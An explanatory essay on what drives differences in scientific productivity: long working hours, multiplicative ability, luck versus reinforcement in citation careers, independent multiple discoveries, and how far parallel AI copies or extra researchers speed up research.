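A grit score might also miss good researchers, because a scientist with the research taste to drop a failing project after two months may score lower on the items about steady goals, even if dropping it was the right decision.

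### What a longer week adds

The clearest evidence on long hours comes from factories. *The Productivity of Working Hours* (Pencavel, 2014) reanalyses records of British munitions workers from the First World War. Its main data are 122 weekly averages of hours and output for four groups of workers in one factory, with weeks ranging from 24 to 72.5 hours. Hours changed mainly because of holidays, illness, shortages of material and the army's demand for shells, so there is less reason to worry that successful workers chose longer weeks. Output was also easy to count.

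Below 49 hours a week, output was proportional to hours. Beyond that point each extra hour added less than the one before, and total output peaked at about 63 hours. Call the output of one hour in a short week one unit. Pencavel fitted a straight line up to 49 hours that runs smoothly into a curve, and with a peak at 63 the curve must be close to:

**output = H − (H − 49)²/28**

Here H is weekly hours, for any H above 49. The formula gives these totals:

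| Weekly hours | Output in units |
|---|---|
| 40 | 40 |
| 49 | 49 |
| 56 | 54.3 |
| 63 | 56 |
| 70 | 54.3 |

Working 63 hours a week instead of 49 added only as much output as seven ordinary hours, and working another seven hours reduced total output. For the same weekly hours, output was about 10% lower when people gave up their Sunday rest to work. Pencavel estimated that a worker would make slightly more in six eight-hour days than in seven ten-hour days.

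Tiredness may also carry over from one week to the next. *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (Pencavel, 2016) examined the hours munitions workers put in during neighbouring weeks, on the hypothesis that a long week leaves too little time to recover before the next. The factory records may understate fatigue, because workers who fell ill from overwork were no longer counted.

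Making fuses and shells is very different from doing science, and the turning point may not be 49 hours for everyone. Among 43 women doing another job in shell-making, output rose in a straight line with hours, though most of them worked fewer than 49 hours. A scientist's week mixes hard thinking, which may tire people much sooner, with email and meetings.

The curve can still give a rough estimate of what longer hours add. The men who became leaders worked 56.5 hours a week in their mid-thirties, and the others worked 49.4. If research tired people exactly as munitions work did, those seven extra hours would have raised output by about 10%. A steady 10% gain is worth having over a career, and it may compound through skills and reputation, but it is very small compared with the sevenfold difference in publications among Polish academics.

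### Which limits an AI shares

An AI doesn't tire over the week, so the bend in Pencavel's curve doesn't apply to it. It needs no Sunday off, and its hundredth hour of work can be as productive as its first. If fatigue were the only limit, an AI running all 168 hours of the week would produce 168 units, compared with a munitions worker's maximum of 56.

Long hours add less when a project spends most of its time waiting for results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each round of a project takes eight hours of preparation followed by a 48-hour experiment, and that each round depends on the results of the last. A person who prepares on Monday has results on Wednesday evening, prepares again on Thursday, and has the second results by Saturday evening, which makes two rounds a week. An AI that works without a break needs 56 hours per round and completes three, so the project moves only one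 and a half times as fast. If the experiment took one hour instead of 48, the person, working five days, would complete five rounds a week and the AI between 18 and 19.

When one munitions workshop installed new machines that were less tiring to use and cut automatically, output per hour rose by about 18%. Some of that gain came from reducing workers' fatigue, which wouldn't be a benefit for an AI. But the speed of the lathe still limits how quickly even a tireless worker can finish a shell.

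Every finished fuse was worth the same, but researchers tend to use their best ideas first, as in the publication quota example. Each extra hour of research would therefore add less even if nobody got tired. An AI that works through the night faces the same decline unless it keeps finding new ideas as good as its earlier ones.

An AI that doesn't tire may still use a long stretch of time poorly. OpenAI's agents, for instance, often need human help with tasks of several hours. If an agent goes wrong in the third hour and nobody notices until morning, the work it does after that may be useless.

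## How much of a scientist's success comes from ability, and how much from luck?

Longer hours explain only a small part of the very large gap between the most productive scientists and their colleagues. *Productivity of a Scientist*, a chapter of a textbook by Dashun Wang and Albert-László Barabási, cites a study of more than 15 million scientists between 1996 and 2011. Fewer than 1% of them published every year, but this group accounted for 41.7% of all papers and 87.1% of the papers with more than 1,000 citations. Few other contests have such a wide gap between competitors. In the 100-metre final at the 2016 Olympics, the winner was only about 1% faster than third place.

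### Small advantages that multiply

William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for inventing the transistor, became curious about these differences while managing a research group at Bell Laboratories. He collected the publication records of researchers at national laboratories such as Los Alamos and Brookhaven, and found that most had published very little, while a few had published many times the average. The number of papers per researcher followed a *lognormal* distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. In 1957 he proposed an explanation for this pattern.

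Shockley suggested that a paper appears only if its author clears eight hurdles: finding a good problem, making progress with it, recognising a worthwhile result, deciding when to stop and write up, writing well enough, profiting from criticism, being determined enough to submit the paper, and making the changes that the journal wants. If p₁ to p₈ are the chances of clearing each hurdle, a scientist's output N is proportional to their product:

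**N ∝ p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈**

A scientist who is 50% better than a colleague at all eight will publish about 26 times as much (1.5⁸). One who is twice as good at three of them and no better at the rest will publish eight times as much. Weaknesses multiply too, so someone who never recognises a worthwhile result publishes nothing, however good they are at everything else.

The model produces a lognormal curve because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, and sums of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve. Suppose that in each of the eight skills, a person at the 90th percentile is 2.8 times as good as a person at the 10th. If the skills are lognormal and independent, a person at the 90th percentile of total output produces about 18 times as much as a person at the 10th. The ratio is larger if people who are good at one skill tend to be good at the others.

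A 26-fold gap between two scientists requires most of the weaker scientist's projects to fail. No chance can exceed 100%, so the stronger scientist can be 50% better at a hurdle only if the weaker one clears it at most two thirds of the time. Someone who clears each of the eight hurdles two thirds of the time finishes about 4% of the projects they start.

Determination is only one item on Shockley's list, and three others (choosing the problem, recognising a result and knowing when to stop) are matters of research taste. In his model, a very determined scientist with poor taste publishes little per project, though they can still start more projects.

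The model is about how many papers people publish, not how many of them matter. The lognormal curve is also weak evidence for the model, because other processes produce the same curve. For example, if each year's output is a random multiple of the previous year's, the output of scientists who start out identical will also end up lognormally distributed.

### Test scores at 13

Researchers can test whether ability matters by measuring it long before a career begins. The psychologist Julian Stanley started the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. It used the SAT, an American university entrance exam, to identify exceptionally able children at about 13, and researchers have followed them into adulthood. In *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths*, Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005) examined 1,975 participants from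 the top 1% of their age group. Twenty years after the test, those whose mathematics scores were in the top quarter of this group were more likely than those in the bottom quarter to have doctorates, patents and academic posts at leading American universities.

On a standard IQ scale, a typical child in the top quarter of the top 1% would score about 145, and one in the bottom quarter about 136. The results therefore count against the popular idea that ability stops mattering for creative work above some threshold, such as an IQ of 120.

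In *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) followed 1,586 participants for more than 25 years. Among people whose highest degree was at the same level (bachelor's, master's or doctorate), those with higher mathematics scores at 13 were more likely to have at least one patent or scientific publication. The study compared people with the same level of degree because high scorers might simply be more likely to enter professions where people publish and patent.

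The scores leave much unexplained. Most people in the top quarter never obtained a patent, and one publication is a low bar for scientific success. Some of the link between scores and success may not come from ability, since parents who help a child do well in mathematics at 13 may also help with the child's education and career.

### Splitting citations into a person and a draw

In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Sinatra, Wang and colleagues used publication records, mainly those of 2,887 physicists, to try to separate lasting personal differences from luck. Physicists tend to publish most when they are young, but after accounting for this, Sinatra and colleagues found that a physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of their papers.

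This would also be true if scientists differed only in how many papers they wrote. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) describes this simpler model, in which each paper's citations are a random draw from those of all papers by all scientists. Two scientists with 50 papers each would then differ only by chance. Real scientists with similar output differ more than that, so Sinatra and colleagues added a personal factor, Q:

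**c = Q × p**

Here c is the number of citations a paper receives in its first ten years. Q is the same for all of a scientist's papers, and p is luck, drawn anew for each paper from the same distribution for everyone. With the same luck, a scientist with twice the Q gets twice the citations. Averaging the logarithms of a scientist's citation counts gives an estimate of their Q, because good and bad luck largely cancel out.

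Q is the same for all of a scientist's papers, so luck alone determines which one does best, and each is equally likely to be the best. As in the equal-odds rule, a scientist's hit rate doesn't change during a career, but the model allows hit rates to differ between people.

Luck matters more for a single paper than for a whole career. Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt (2025) simulated the Q-model in *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity*, giving the logarithm of Q a variance of 0.2 and the logarithm of luck a variance of 1. With these settings, differences in Q account for a sixth of the variation in log citations between single papers (0.2 out of 1.2). But luck averages out over several papers, so Q accounts for half of the variation between scientists' averages over five papers, and for 80% over 20 papers.

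With the same settings, a scientist at the 90th percentile has about three times the Q of one at the 10th. Suppose Clara's Q is 10 and David's is 30, so their typical papers get 10 and 30 citations.

| Citations needed for a hit | Clara's hit rate | David's hit rate | Papers Clara needs for each of David's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14% | 50% | 3.7 |
| 100 | 1.1% | 11% | 11 |
| 300 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 32 |

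Clara can make up for a lower Q by writing more papers, but the rarer the hit, the more extra papers she needs. Similarly, if AI researchers had a lower Q than human experts, they would need more copies to match the humans on rarer hits.

*Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) applies the same model to other creative fields and gets results consistent with those for science. The model doesn't describe changes during a career as well. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* notes that the model was designed mainly to capture differences between people, and a constant Q can't explain why a scientist's best papers cluster together.

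A high Q doesn't necessarily mean high ability. In Northeastern University's *New study*, Roberta Sinatra says that Q "is not a measure of the quality of a scientist". It reflects how other scientists receive a person's work, which may depend on that person's institution, location and gender.

Citation habits could also produce lasting differences between scientists. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* cites evidence, based on repeated misprints, that scientists copy about 80% of their citations from other papers' reference lists. It proposes a model in which people are more likely to copy a citation if the cited author already has many citations.

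### The same data without any talent

More detailed citation records can't show whether Q reflects lasting personal differences. Gelastopoulos and colleagues built a model in which all scientists start out equal and success leads to more success, a process they call reinforcement. They proved that this model generates exactly the same data as the Q-model.

A simpler example shows how this can happen. An urn holds one black ball and one red ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour, then repeats this many times. Early luck matters a lot, because each black ball drawn makes black more likely next time. The chance that the first two draws are both black is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3.

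Now suppose there is no urn and each person has a fixed chance of producing a black ball, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Averaged over everyone, the chance of two black balls is again 1/3. The two processes also give every longer sequence the same probability, so no statistical test on the colours can distinguish them.

In the Q-model's twin, a scientist's earlier papers take the place of Q. With the variances given above, the expected log citations of the next paper are:

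**(5 × the average for all scientists + the sum for the scientist's earlier papers) ÷ (5 + the number of earlier papers)**

The 5 is the variance of luck divided by the variance of Q. Everyone starts as if they had published five average papers, and each real paper raises or lowers the expectation. The twin also adds random noise, which shrinks slightly over the career.

Suppose a scientist's first paper gets 3.3 times the typical number of citations, which puts the natural logarithm of its citation count 1.2 above average. In the twin, the next paper's expected logarithm is 1.2/6 = 0.2 above average, or about 22% more citations than is typical. The Q-model gives the same forecast for a different reason. The first paper's success is probably mostly luck, but it is also some evidence of a high Q.

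| | Q-model | Reinforcement twin |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between scientists at the start | Each has a fixed Q | None |
| Why early success predicts later success | It is a sign of a high Q | It helps later papers |
| Forecast after the successful first paper | 22% above typical | 22% above typical |
| Effect of giving someone an undeserved success | None on later papers | Lasting benefit to later papers |

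Gelastopoulos and colleagues also proved, more generally, that any set of career records could come from a model with only personal differences, a model with only reinforcement, or a mixture of the two. Some of these models are less believable than others because they would need very strange rules to fit the data.

The Q-model is simpler than its twin, which needs its noise to shrink at one particular rate and so looks contrived. Gelastopoulos and colleagues argue that this is a reason to prefer the Q-model only if real careers have the property that makes it simple, which is that the order of a scientist's papers doesn't matter. They marked each paper as above or below its author's median and counted the unbroken runs of each kind. Real careers had far fewer runs than any of 10,000 shuffled versions, so papers of similar success tend to cluster together.

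This weakens the case for the Q-model's simplicity, but it doesn't support the twin, which makes the same wrong prediction. Fixed personal differences could still be the main cause. Data from an online music experiment failed the same test even when listeners couldn't see which songs others had downloaded, so one download could not have encouraged the next.

If stable ability causes most of the differences in scientists' success, replacing weaker researchers with stronger ones should bring many more discoveries. If the differences come mostly from famous scientists being cited more, replacing researchers would change who gets the credit more than what anyone discovers. Success can also increase a scientist's real output, though, because it brings more money, equipment and students.

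### Evidence that could separate them

The clearest test would be to give some scientists a success at random and follow their later work. Grant competitions come close, because applicants just above and just below the cut-off should be about equally good. Gelastopoulos and colleagues cite a European competition in which narrow winners later won about twice as much money in other competitions as narrow losers. This is good evidence that winning one grant helps scientists win more, but it doesn't show whether the winners made more discoveries.

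Traits measured before a career begins provide evidence of real personal differences. Reinforcement during the career can't easily explain by itself why test scores at 13 are linked to later patents, because the scores came first. But reinforcement may enlarge an early advantage. A slightly better student may get into a better doctoral programme, which then leads to a better job. The grant results and the test scores suggest that personal differences and reinforcement both matter, but they don't show how much each contributes.

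Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, tried to separate temporary momentum from lasting differences among programmers. They counted how many other software packages came to depend on each person's work, and measured how closely the success of one project matched that of a project *k* places later in the same career. They fitted the correlation to this curve:

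**r(k) = A + Bρᵏ**

A is the part of the correlation that remains however far apart the projects are, as the effect of a stable personal advantage should. The other term fades with distance because ρ is less than 1, which is what we would expect of momentum from a recent success. In the main analysis, the stable part accounted for about a fifth of the persistence in a programmer's success, and momentum for the rest. The estimate of the stable part is probably too low, because the analysis included the many projects that no other package depended on.

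The stable part still might not be ability. In the Q-model's twin, early success has a permanent effect, so the correlation between two papers also doesn't fade as they get further apart. A programmer's visibility may also last for years. Ibrahim and Zaki therefore interpret the stable factor as a mixture of skill, accumulated visibility and position on the platform.

They also compared the same people before and after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. The weight of the stable factor showed no detectable change beyond what career ageing would explain, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable change in either direction.

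### What professors would pay for more research money

We can also estimate differences between researchers without using citations. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, asked American professors how much salary they would give up for more research funding. A professor who expects to do a lot with an extra dollar of funding should be willing to give up more salary for it.

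In the simplest version, a researcher turns each unit of funding into α units of knowledge and values each unit of knowledge at *p* dollars, so they would pay at most α × *p* for another unit of funding. If everyone values knowledge equally, we can use these amounts to compare researchers' productivity without counting discoveries. A professor who would pay 30 cents for a dollar of funding would then be three times as productive as one who would pay 10 cents.

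Professors in the survey considered hypothetical changes to their jobs over five years. They gave the lowest salary they would accept in exchange for an extra $250,000 or $1 million in guaranteed funding, or for losing all their administrative duties. They also gave the salary they would want for taking on 20 more hours of duties a month. The median professor would pay 10 cents for a dollar of research funding and $68 to avoid an hour of administration.

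People may want more funding for reasons other than productivity, so the full model also takes account of salaries, working time and preferences. It treats a researcher's output Y as:

**Y = α × B^γ × R^(1−γ)**

B is the research budget, R is the time spent on research, and γ is how much the work depends on money. Doubling both the budget and the time doubles the output. The productivity term α is close to ability as defined at the start.

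Within broad fields such as the natural sciences, researchers at the 90th percentile of α were about 52 times as productive as those at the 10th. After controls for narrower fields and other differences, the ratio was about 29. The same ratio for manufacturing firms is usually between 1.5 and 5. A ratio of 29 is less surprising if Shockley was right that advantages multiply. Eight independent lognormal skills, multiplied together, would produce it if the 90th percentile on each skill were only 3.3 times the 10th.

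Differences in productivity accounted for 46% of the variation in the logarithm of output, or 80% if one ignores how productivity varies with funding, time and dependence on money. Because these factors are related, there is no single correct way to divide the variation between them, so "about half" is only a rough answer.

The estimates pass some basic checks. Professors with higher estimated productivity also tended to have more publications and citations. After adjusting for field, professors at the 90th percentile for citations had 56 times as many as those at the 10th. Only 3.3% of the professors who received the survey completed it, but Bertolotti and colleagues found that they had similar publication and grant records to those who didn't.

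The survey's main weakness is that it measures professors' beliefs about their future productivity. An overconfident professor will look more productive than an equally good but modest one. The choices were also hypothetical, so nobody had to give up any salary. If some researchers have help or equipment that the survey missed, the model will attribute the benefits to their productivity. Bertolotti and colleagues therefore regard their figures as plausible upper bounds on the real differences in productivity.

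The model also suggests that funding doesn't always go to the people who would use it best. In the model, changing how much funding and administrative work each professor gets, without increasing any field's total funding, could raise scientific output by about 160%. This estimate is also an upper bound. Researchers with strong publication and grant records tended to have slightly more resources than was optimal in the model, as one would expect if past success attracts money.

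That pattern makes it harder to interpret α as ability. A professor with a well-equipped laboratory, experienced staff and a famous name may correctly expect more from another dollar than an equally able colleague without them. Bertolotti and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the productivity they measured is fixed ability and how much is advantage accumulated over a career.

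## Do more independent attempts find a hard idea sooner?

More independent attempts find a hard idea sooner if each has some chance of success. But some hard ideas might have to wait for one particular person, and career records can't rule that out because they compare people who worked on different problems. A better test is whether people working separately arrive at the same idea. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, Darwin and Wallace both thought of natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed rival telephone applications with the US patent office on the same day. Sociologists call such discoveries *multiples*, and they call discoveries made by only one person or team *singletons*.

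In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 multiples, which are discoveries made independently by more than one person. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, explains that such lists are meant to show that someone else would have come up with relativity if Einstein had died in childhood. Abstract ideas can be multiples too. Two people proved Cook's theorem, a foundation of the P versus NP problem, at about the same time, as Whitty (2014) notes in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*.

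The sociologist Robert Merton went further in a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*. He proposed that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", so singletons are the cases that need a special explanation. An apparent singleton may be a discovery that the other searchers heard about before they finished.

*Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) describes a genius as equivalent to a "considerable array" of less talented scientists. Others would eventually make all of the genius's discoveries, but it would take many people to do so. Merton also noted that historians know who made a discovery, but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. So nobody knows how many scientists, of what ability, it takes to make a solution likely.

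### Multiples by chance

Simonton replied that luck alone would produce about as many multiples as historians have found. Suppose that 1,000 researchers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting on a particular idea. On average one of them will find it, but some ideas will have several finders and others none. The Poisson distribution gives the probability that exactly *k* people find an idea:

**P(k) = μᵏ × e^(−μ) ÷ k!**

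Here μ (mu) is the average number of finders per idea, and k! is 1 × 2 × … × k, with 0! equal to 1. For an average of one finder per idea, the formula gives:

| Number of finders | Share of ideas |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| One | 37% |
| Two | 18% |
| Three | 6% |
| Four or more | 2% |

About 26% of the ideas are multiples, meaning that more than one person finds them independently, although none was bound to be found. More than a third of all ideas are never found. Simonton's *Abstracts 1-199*, a list of his own publications, reports that a Poisson distribution accounts for almost all the variation in the number of finders in Merton's collection and in the 1922 list. A later test on 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors favoured chance as an explanation over both genius and the spirit of the times.

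About 90 entries in the 1922 list name two independent finders, 35 name three, ten name four, and 13 name five or more. In a Poisson distribution with mean μ, the ratio of triples to pairs is μ/3, so the list implies an average of about 1.2 finders per idea. At that average, people would miss 30% of ideas, find 36% once and find 34% more than once. The formula also predicts about ten entries with four finders, which matches the list, but it predicts only about three with five or more, compared with the 13 listed.

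*Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) reports the same excess of discoveries with many finders in four collections, including Merton's 264 multiples and 1,434 that Simonton gathered. A likely reason is that the simple model gives every idea the same μ, although far more people look for some ideas than for others. For example, the 1922 list has nine claimants for the telescope, though several of the claims are doubtful.

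Li and colleagues reject the Poisson model but still conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable. Their collection of multiples only weakly supports this. They used the disruption index, which is high when later papers cite a work without citing the earlier work it built on, and counted two high-scoring papers as the same discovery if both had displaced the same earlier paper. Two quite different ideas could pass that test. The index can also miss real multiples. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, show that a single citation from one twin paper to the other can move a paper from the highest possible score to the lowest.

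Simonton (2018), in *Is isolation or networking the pathway to genius?*, gives another argument that discoveries are not inevitable. If they were, he says, discoveries made independently by many people should be more common than those made by two, but those made by two outnumber all other multiple discoveries combined. This is less convincing than it looks, because few people would make even an inevitable discovery independently once it was published. Simonton himself notes that the average gap between duplicate discoveries fell from about 86 years in the 16th century to about two years in the 20th, and attributes this to faster communication.

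He also objects to the lists themselves. John Dollond, one of two credited inventors of a lens that corrects colour distortion, had learned of the other's earlier design. Newton's calculus differed so much from Leibniz's that it held back English mathematics for over a century. A stricter list would be shorter, and would make any one idea look less likely to be found by a second person.

In Simonton's model, if one of the 1,000 researchers is removed, each idea that person would have found still has a 63% chance of occurring to one of the other 999. The world therefore loses, on average, more than a third of that person's ideas. This only partly supports Simonton's conclusion that physics would look very different if Newton or Einstein had died in infancy.

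### The ideas that nobody found

The share of missed ideas is a prediction, since nobody can list the ideas that people never had, and it depends heavily on how many very hard ideas there are. Suppose that besides 1,000 ideas with an average of one finder each, there are 10,000 harder ideas with an average of 0.01. The harder group would probably add no more than one multiple to the 264 from the easier group, but the share of ideas that nobody found would rise from 37% to 93%. A list of multiples is therefore good evidence that many people can find some ideas, but almost no evidence about the hardest ones.

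Modern studies avoid some of the problems with historical lists by starting from all the work in a field. Clancy reviews several:

| Evidence | Share with an independent duplicate |
|---|---|
| Survey of 1,947 academics, 1966 | About 2.5% of projects |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% of proteins |
| New technical terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | 5.6% of terms |
| US patent applications, roughly 1996–2012 | 0.02% of applications |

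The protein figure, from the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, is probably the most reliable. Structural biologists normally submit each finished structure to a shared databank, which keeps it confidential until publication, so Hill and Stein could see when two teams had worked on closely related proteins without knowing of each other's results. The survey figure is an extrapolation. In 1966, 1.2% of the academics said someone had already beaten them to their current project, and Clancy doubles this, assuming they were on average halfway through. He thinks the figure for technical terms is too high, because one author may have used a new term in several papers.

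If ideas had one finder each on average, 42% of the ideas that anyone found would be multiples, which is much higher than these rates. A rate of 2.9% would require an average of about 0.06 finders per idea, and people would then miss 94% of ideas.

Published duplicates understate how many people could have found an idea. A team that reads about a rival's result halfway through a project may abandon the project and leave no published duplicate. Many researchers never start, because they check what is already known before choosing a problem. Others make a discovery and don't publish it. Several of Henry Cavendish's discoveries came to light only after other scientists had made them again.

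Patents provide a small test of how much publicity reduces duplicated work. When the US patent office began publishing applications after 18 months rather than when it granted the patent, the number of later applications that overlapped with pending ones fell by 5% to 15%. Some inventors had evidently been duplicating work because they couldn't see the pending applications. Most of the overlap remained, so secrecy wasn't its main cause.

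Clancy also asks how long it would take someone else to publish an idea if the first finder gave up. If the chance of that happening is 2% to 3% each year, the chance that nobody publishes the idea within 20 years is between 54% and 67%. For an important idea with a 10% yearly chance, it is 12%. Important ideas seem to attract more researchers. Proteins with duplicate discoveries received 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the others, and the most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

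This leaves little backup for important ideas that look unimportant until somebody has them. Few people work on such ideas, so if one of them gives up, the next attempt may be decades away. Extra researchers would help most with these ideas, but only if some of them chose problems that don't yet look promising.

### How numbers shorten the wait

Suppose that each searcher has a steady rate of success *r* per year, and that nobody's failure affects anyone else's chances. The probability that one searcher has found nothing after *t* years is e^(−rt). The probability that N searchers have all found nothing is that number multiplied by itself N times, or e^(−Nrt). This is the same as for one searcher working N times as fast, so:

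**expected wait = 1 ÷ (N × r)**

If each researcher independently finds the idea at a rate of 2% a year, one researcher would need 50 years on average, and a hundred would need six months. The expected total labour is the same in both cases, at 50 researcher-years.

Weaker researchers can also make up for a lower rate of success through numbers. If a very good researcher finds a hard idea at ten times the rate of an ordinary one, ten ordinary researchers working independently will on average find it just as soon. This is a simple version of Merton's comparison between a genius and an array of other scientists. It requires the ordinary researchers to have some chance of success, however small.

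The wait also can't be shorter than a single attempt. If an attempt takes a year and succeeds 2% of the time, 100 researchers will need about 1.15 years on average, and a million will still need one year.

Extra searchers add less and less to the chance of success by a given date. If each has a 1% chance of solving a problem this year, the first hundred together have a 63% chance. A second hundred raises it to 87%, and a third to 95%. Merton thought research funders should look for the point where another searcher no longer adds much, instead of treating all duplication as waste. One competent scientist may be enough for a routine problem, but he argued that cutting the number of searchers on a hard and basic one could mean that nobody finds the answer at the time.

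The chance of success per attempt depends heavily on how someone poses the problem. Simonton's *Creativity in Science* recounts an informal experiment by the psychologist Herbert Simon. At lunch, Simon told eight colleagues who were good at applied mathematics that he had data that followed one kind of curve at large values and a straight line at small ones. He asked each for a smooth formula that would fit both. Five produced one within minutes. Without knowing it, they had reached Max Planck's formula for the radiation of hot objects, part of the work for which Planck won a Nobel prize.

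If five in eight is the true success rate, there is an 86% chance that at least one of two such mathematicians working independently would find the formula. But Simon had removed the physics and told them what kind of answer to look for, and some may have half-remembered the formula from their studies. Planck also went on to explain why the formula holds, which required assuming that energy comes in discrete amounts. The experiment is good evidence that many people can take a step once someone has isolated it, but not that many could have isolated it themselves.

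### When every copy has the same blind spot

A thousand copies of one AI model have all had the same training, while a thousand scientists have had different teachers, read different books and failed at different things. A language model picks its words partly at random, so copies can give different answers to the same question, but they all draw on the same knowledge and habits.

Suppose that a model can come up with 100 ideas for solving a problem, and that each copy picks one of them at random and tests it. If the right idea is among the 100, each copy has a 1% chance of picking it. If it isn't, no copy will ever find it. Let *q* be the probability that the right idea is among them, and *p* the chance that a copy picks it if so. Then the probability that at least one of N copies succeeds is:

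**q × (1 − (1 − p)ᴺ)**

The part in brackets approaches 1 as N grows, so the expression never exceeds q. The table uses q = 0.3 and p = 0.01, and compares the copies with fully independent searchers with the same 0.3% chance of success on a single attempt.

| Number of attempts | Copies with a shared blind spot | Independent searchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| 100 | 19% | 26% |
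| 1,000 | 30% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 30% | Almost 100% |

With ten attempts, the two groups are almost impossible to tell apart, so a small trial would not reveal the ceiling. Someone who measured the success rate on a few attempts and assumed the attempts were independent would expect 1,000 copies to almost certainly succeed, but they would fail 70% of the time.

Coordination helps up to a point. A hundred copies choosing at random would test only about 63 different ideas, because many would pick the same ones. Giving each copy a different idea from the list would cover the whole list and reach the full 30% instead of 19%. Real models probably favor some ideas over others, which makes coordination more valuable. Anthropic's research agents, for instance, settled on similar ideas when nobody gave them different directions. But coordination doesn't help if the model's list lacks the right idea.

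Failed attempts also give evidence about whether the right idea is on the model's list. After 100 failed random attempts, the probability that it is falls from 30% to about 14%. After 1,000, it is about 1 in 50,000, and running more copies would waste money. If the searchers were independent and had a known success rate, past failures would be no reason to stop.

Adding a different model may help more than adding copies of the same one. Suppose three models each have a 30% chance of having the right idea on their list, independently of one another. Splitting 1,000 attempts among them gives a 64% chance of success, more than twice the most that any one of them could reach alone. This is the best case, because models that learned from much the same text are likely to miss many of the same ideas. If all three had exactly the same gaps, the chance would still be 30%.

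When politics has kept human researchers apart, they have worked as something like separate models. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and international conferences with speakers from both sides mostly stopped. Judging by the titles of their papers, the two groups' research grew less alike with each year of the war. The Cold War divided mathematicians for much longer. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. When contact with Soviet mathematicians became easier, he learned that they had done a lot of work on such problems.

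The Americans Diaconis asked seem to have shared a blind spot on this problem. So human searchers aren't fully independent either, and the right-hand column of the table is too optimistic for them. Isolation also left each side without some of the other's results for decades.

### Many attempts at many problems

*Repeated sampling* means giving a model the same problem many times and counting it as solved if any attempt succeeds. Across a set of problems, the expected share solved is the average of 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, where N is the number of attempts per problem and p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, which varies by problem. Suppose a test has 100 problems, and each attempt has a 50% chance of success on 40 of them, a 1% chance on another 30, and no chance on the last 30.

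| Attempts per problem | Problems solved, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 |
| 10 | 43 |
| 100 | 59 |
| 1,000 | 70 |
| 10,000 | 70 |

The early gains come mostly from problems that the model solves half the time. After about ten attempts, nearly all of these are solved, and the slower gains come from problems it solves 1% of the time. The total then stops at 70, because the remaining problems need an idea that none of the copies will have.

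The first 100 attempts at each problem wouldn't be enough to predict how many the model could eventually solve. If the last 30 problems had a success rate of one in a million instead of zero, the model would still solve about 59 problems with 100 attempts each and 70 with 1,000, but about 89 with a million.

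## How much faster does research go when many more people or AIs work at once?

With ten times as many researchers, a field will probably move faster, but not ten times as fast. Some of the newcomers repeat each other's work, others wait for results, and everyone spends more time keeping up with everyone else. Economists fold all of this into a single exponent. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this equation for research on AI algorithms:

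**Ȧ = θ × A^φ × F^λ**

A is the quality of the algorithms researchers have found so far, and Ȧ is how fast that quality improves. F is the research effort, which combines the work of people or AIs with the computing power they use for experiments. The constant θ (theta) sets the overall scale.

The exponent φ (phi) describes how past progress affects new progress. Suppose φ is 0.5 and A, the quality of algorithms, quadruples. A^φ then doubles, so improvements come twice as fast in absolute terms, but the percentage growth rate halves because A itself is four times as large. If φ were above 1, growth would keep accelerating even with a fixed number of human researchers. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible.

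The last exponent, λ (lambda), is the *parallelization exponent*. If computing power grows in proportion to the number of researchers, so does F, and λ alone determines how the pace responds. Ten times as many researchers means ten times the pace at λ = 1, but 2.5 times the pace (10^0.4) at λ = 0.4. At λ = 0.4, fifty times as many researchers means about 4.8 times the pace, and doubling the pace takes 5.7 times as many.

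We can also use λ to convert an increase in the number of researchers into an equivalent increase in their speed. At λ = 0.4, having fifty times as many researchers speeds up research as much as making the existing ones work 4.8 times as fast.

### Where the estimates come from

Nobody has a good measurement of λ, because steady growth reveals only a ratio. When research effort and algorithms both grow at constant rates, the equation implies:

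**growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of F = λ ÷ (1 − φ)**

Suppose both grow at the same rate, so the ratio is 1. That ratio fits λ = 1 with φ = 0 as well as it fits λ = 0.4 with φ = 0.6. The two cases have the same history, but they differ in how much research would speed up if the number of researchers suddenly rose, as it effectively would if research were automated. A tenfold rise would make research 10 times as fast in the first case and 2.5 times as fast in the second.

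*GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, has this problem. It takes a ratio of 1.25 from earlier work on software, assumes λ is 0.4, and then sets the remaining parameter to fit.

The ratio is also uncertain. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) reports a ratio of 0.825 for computer chess, the area with the best data. The 90% interval is 0.8 to 2.4 for computer vision and 0.2 to 3.1 for linear programming, a standard optimisation method. The results also depend on what the analyst assumed before looking at the data.

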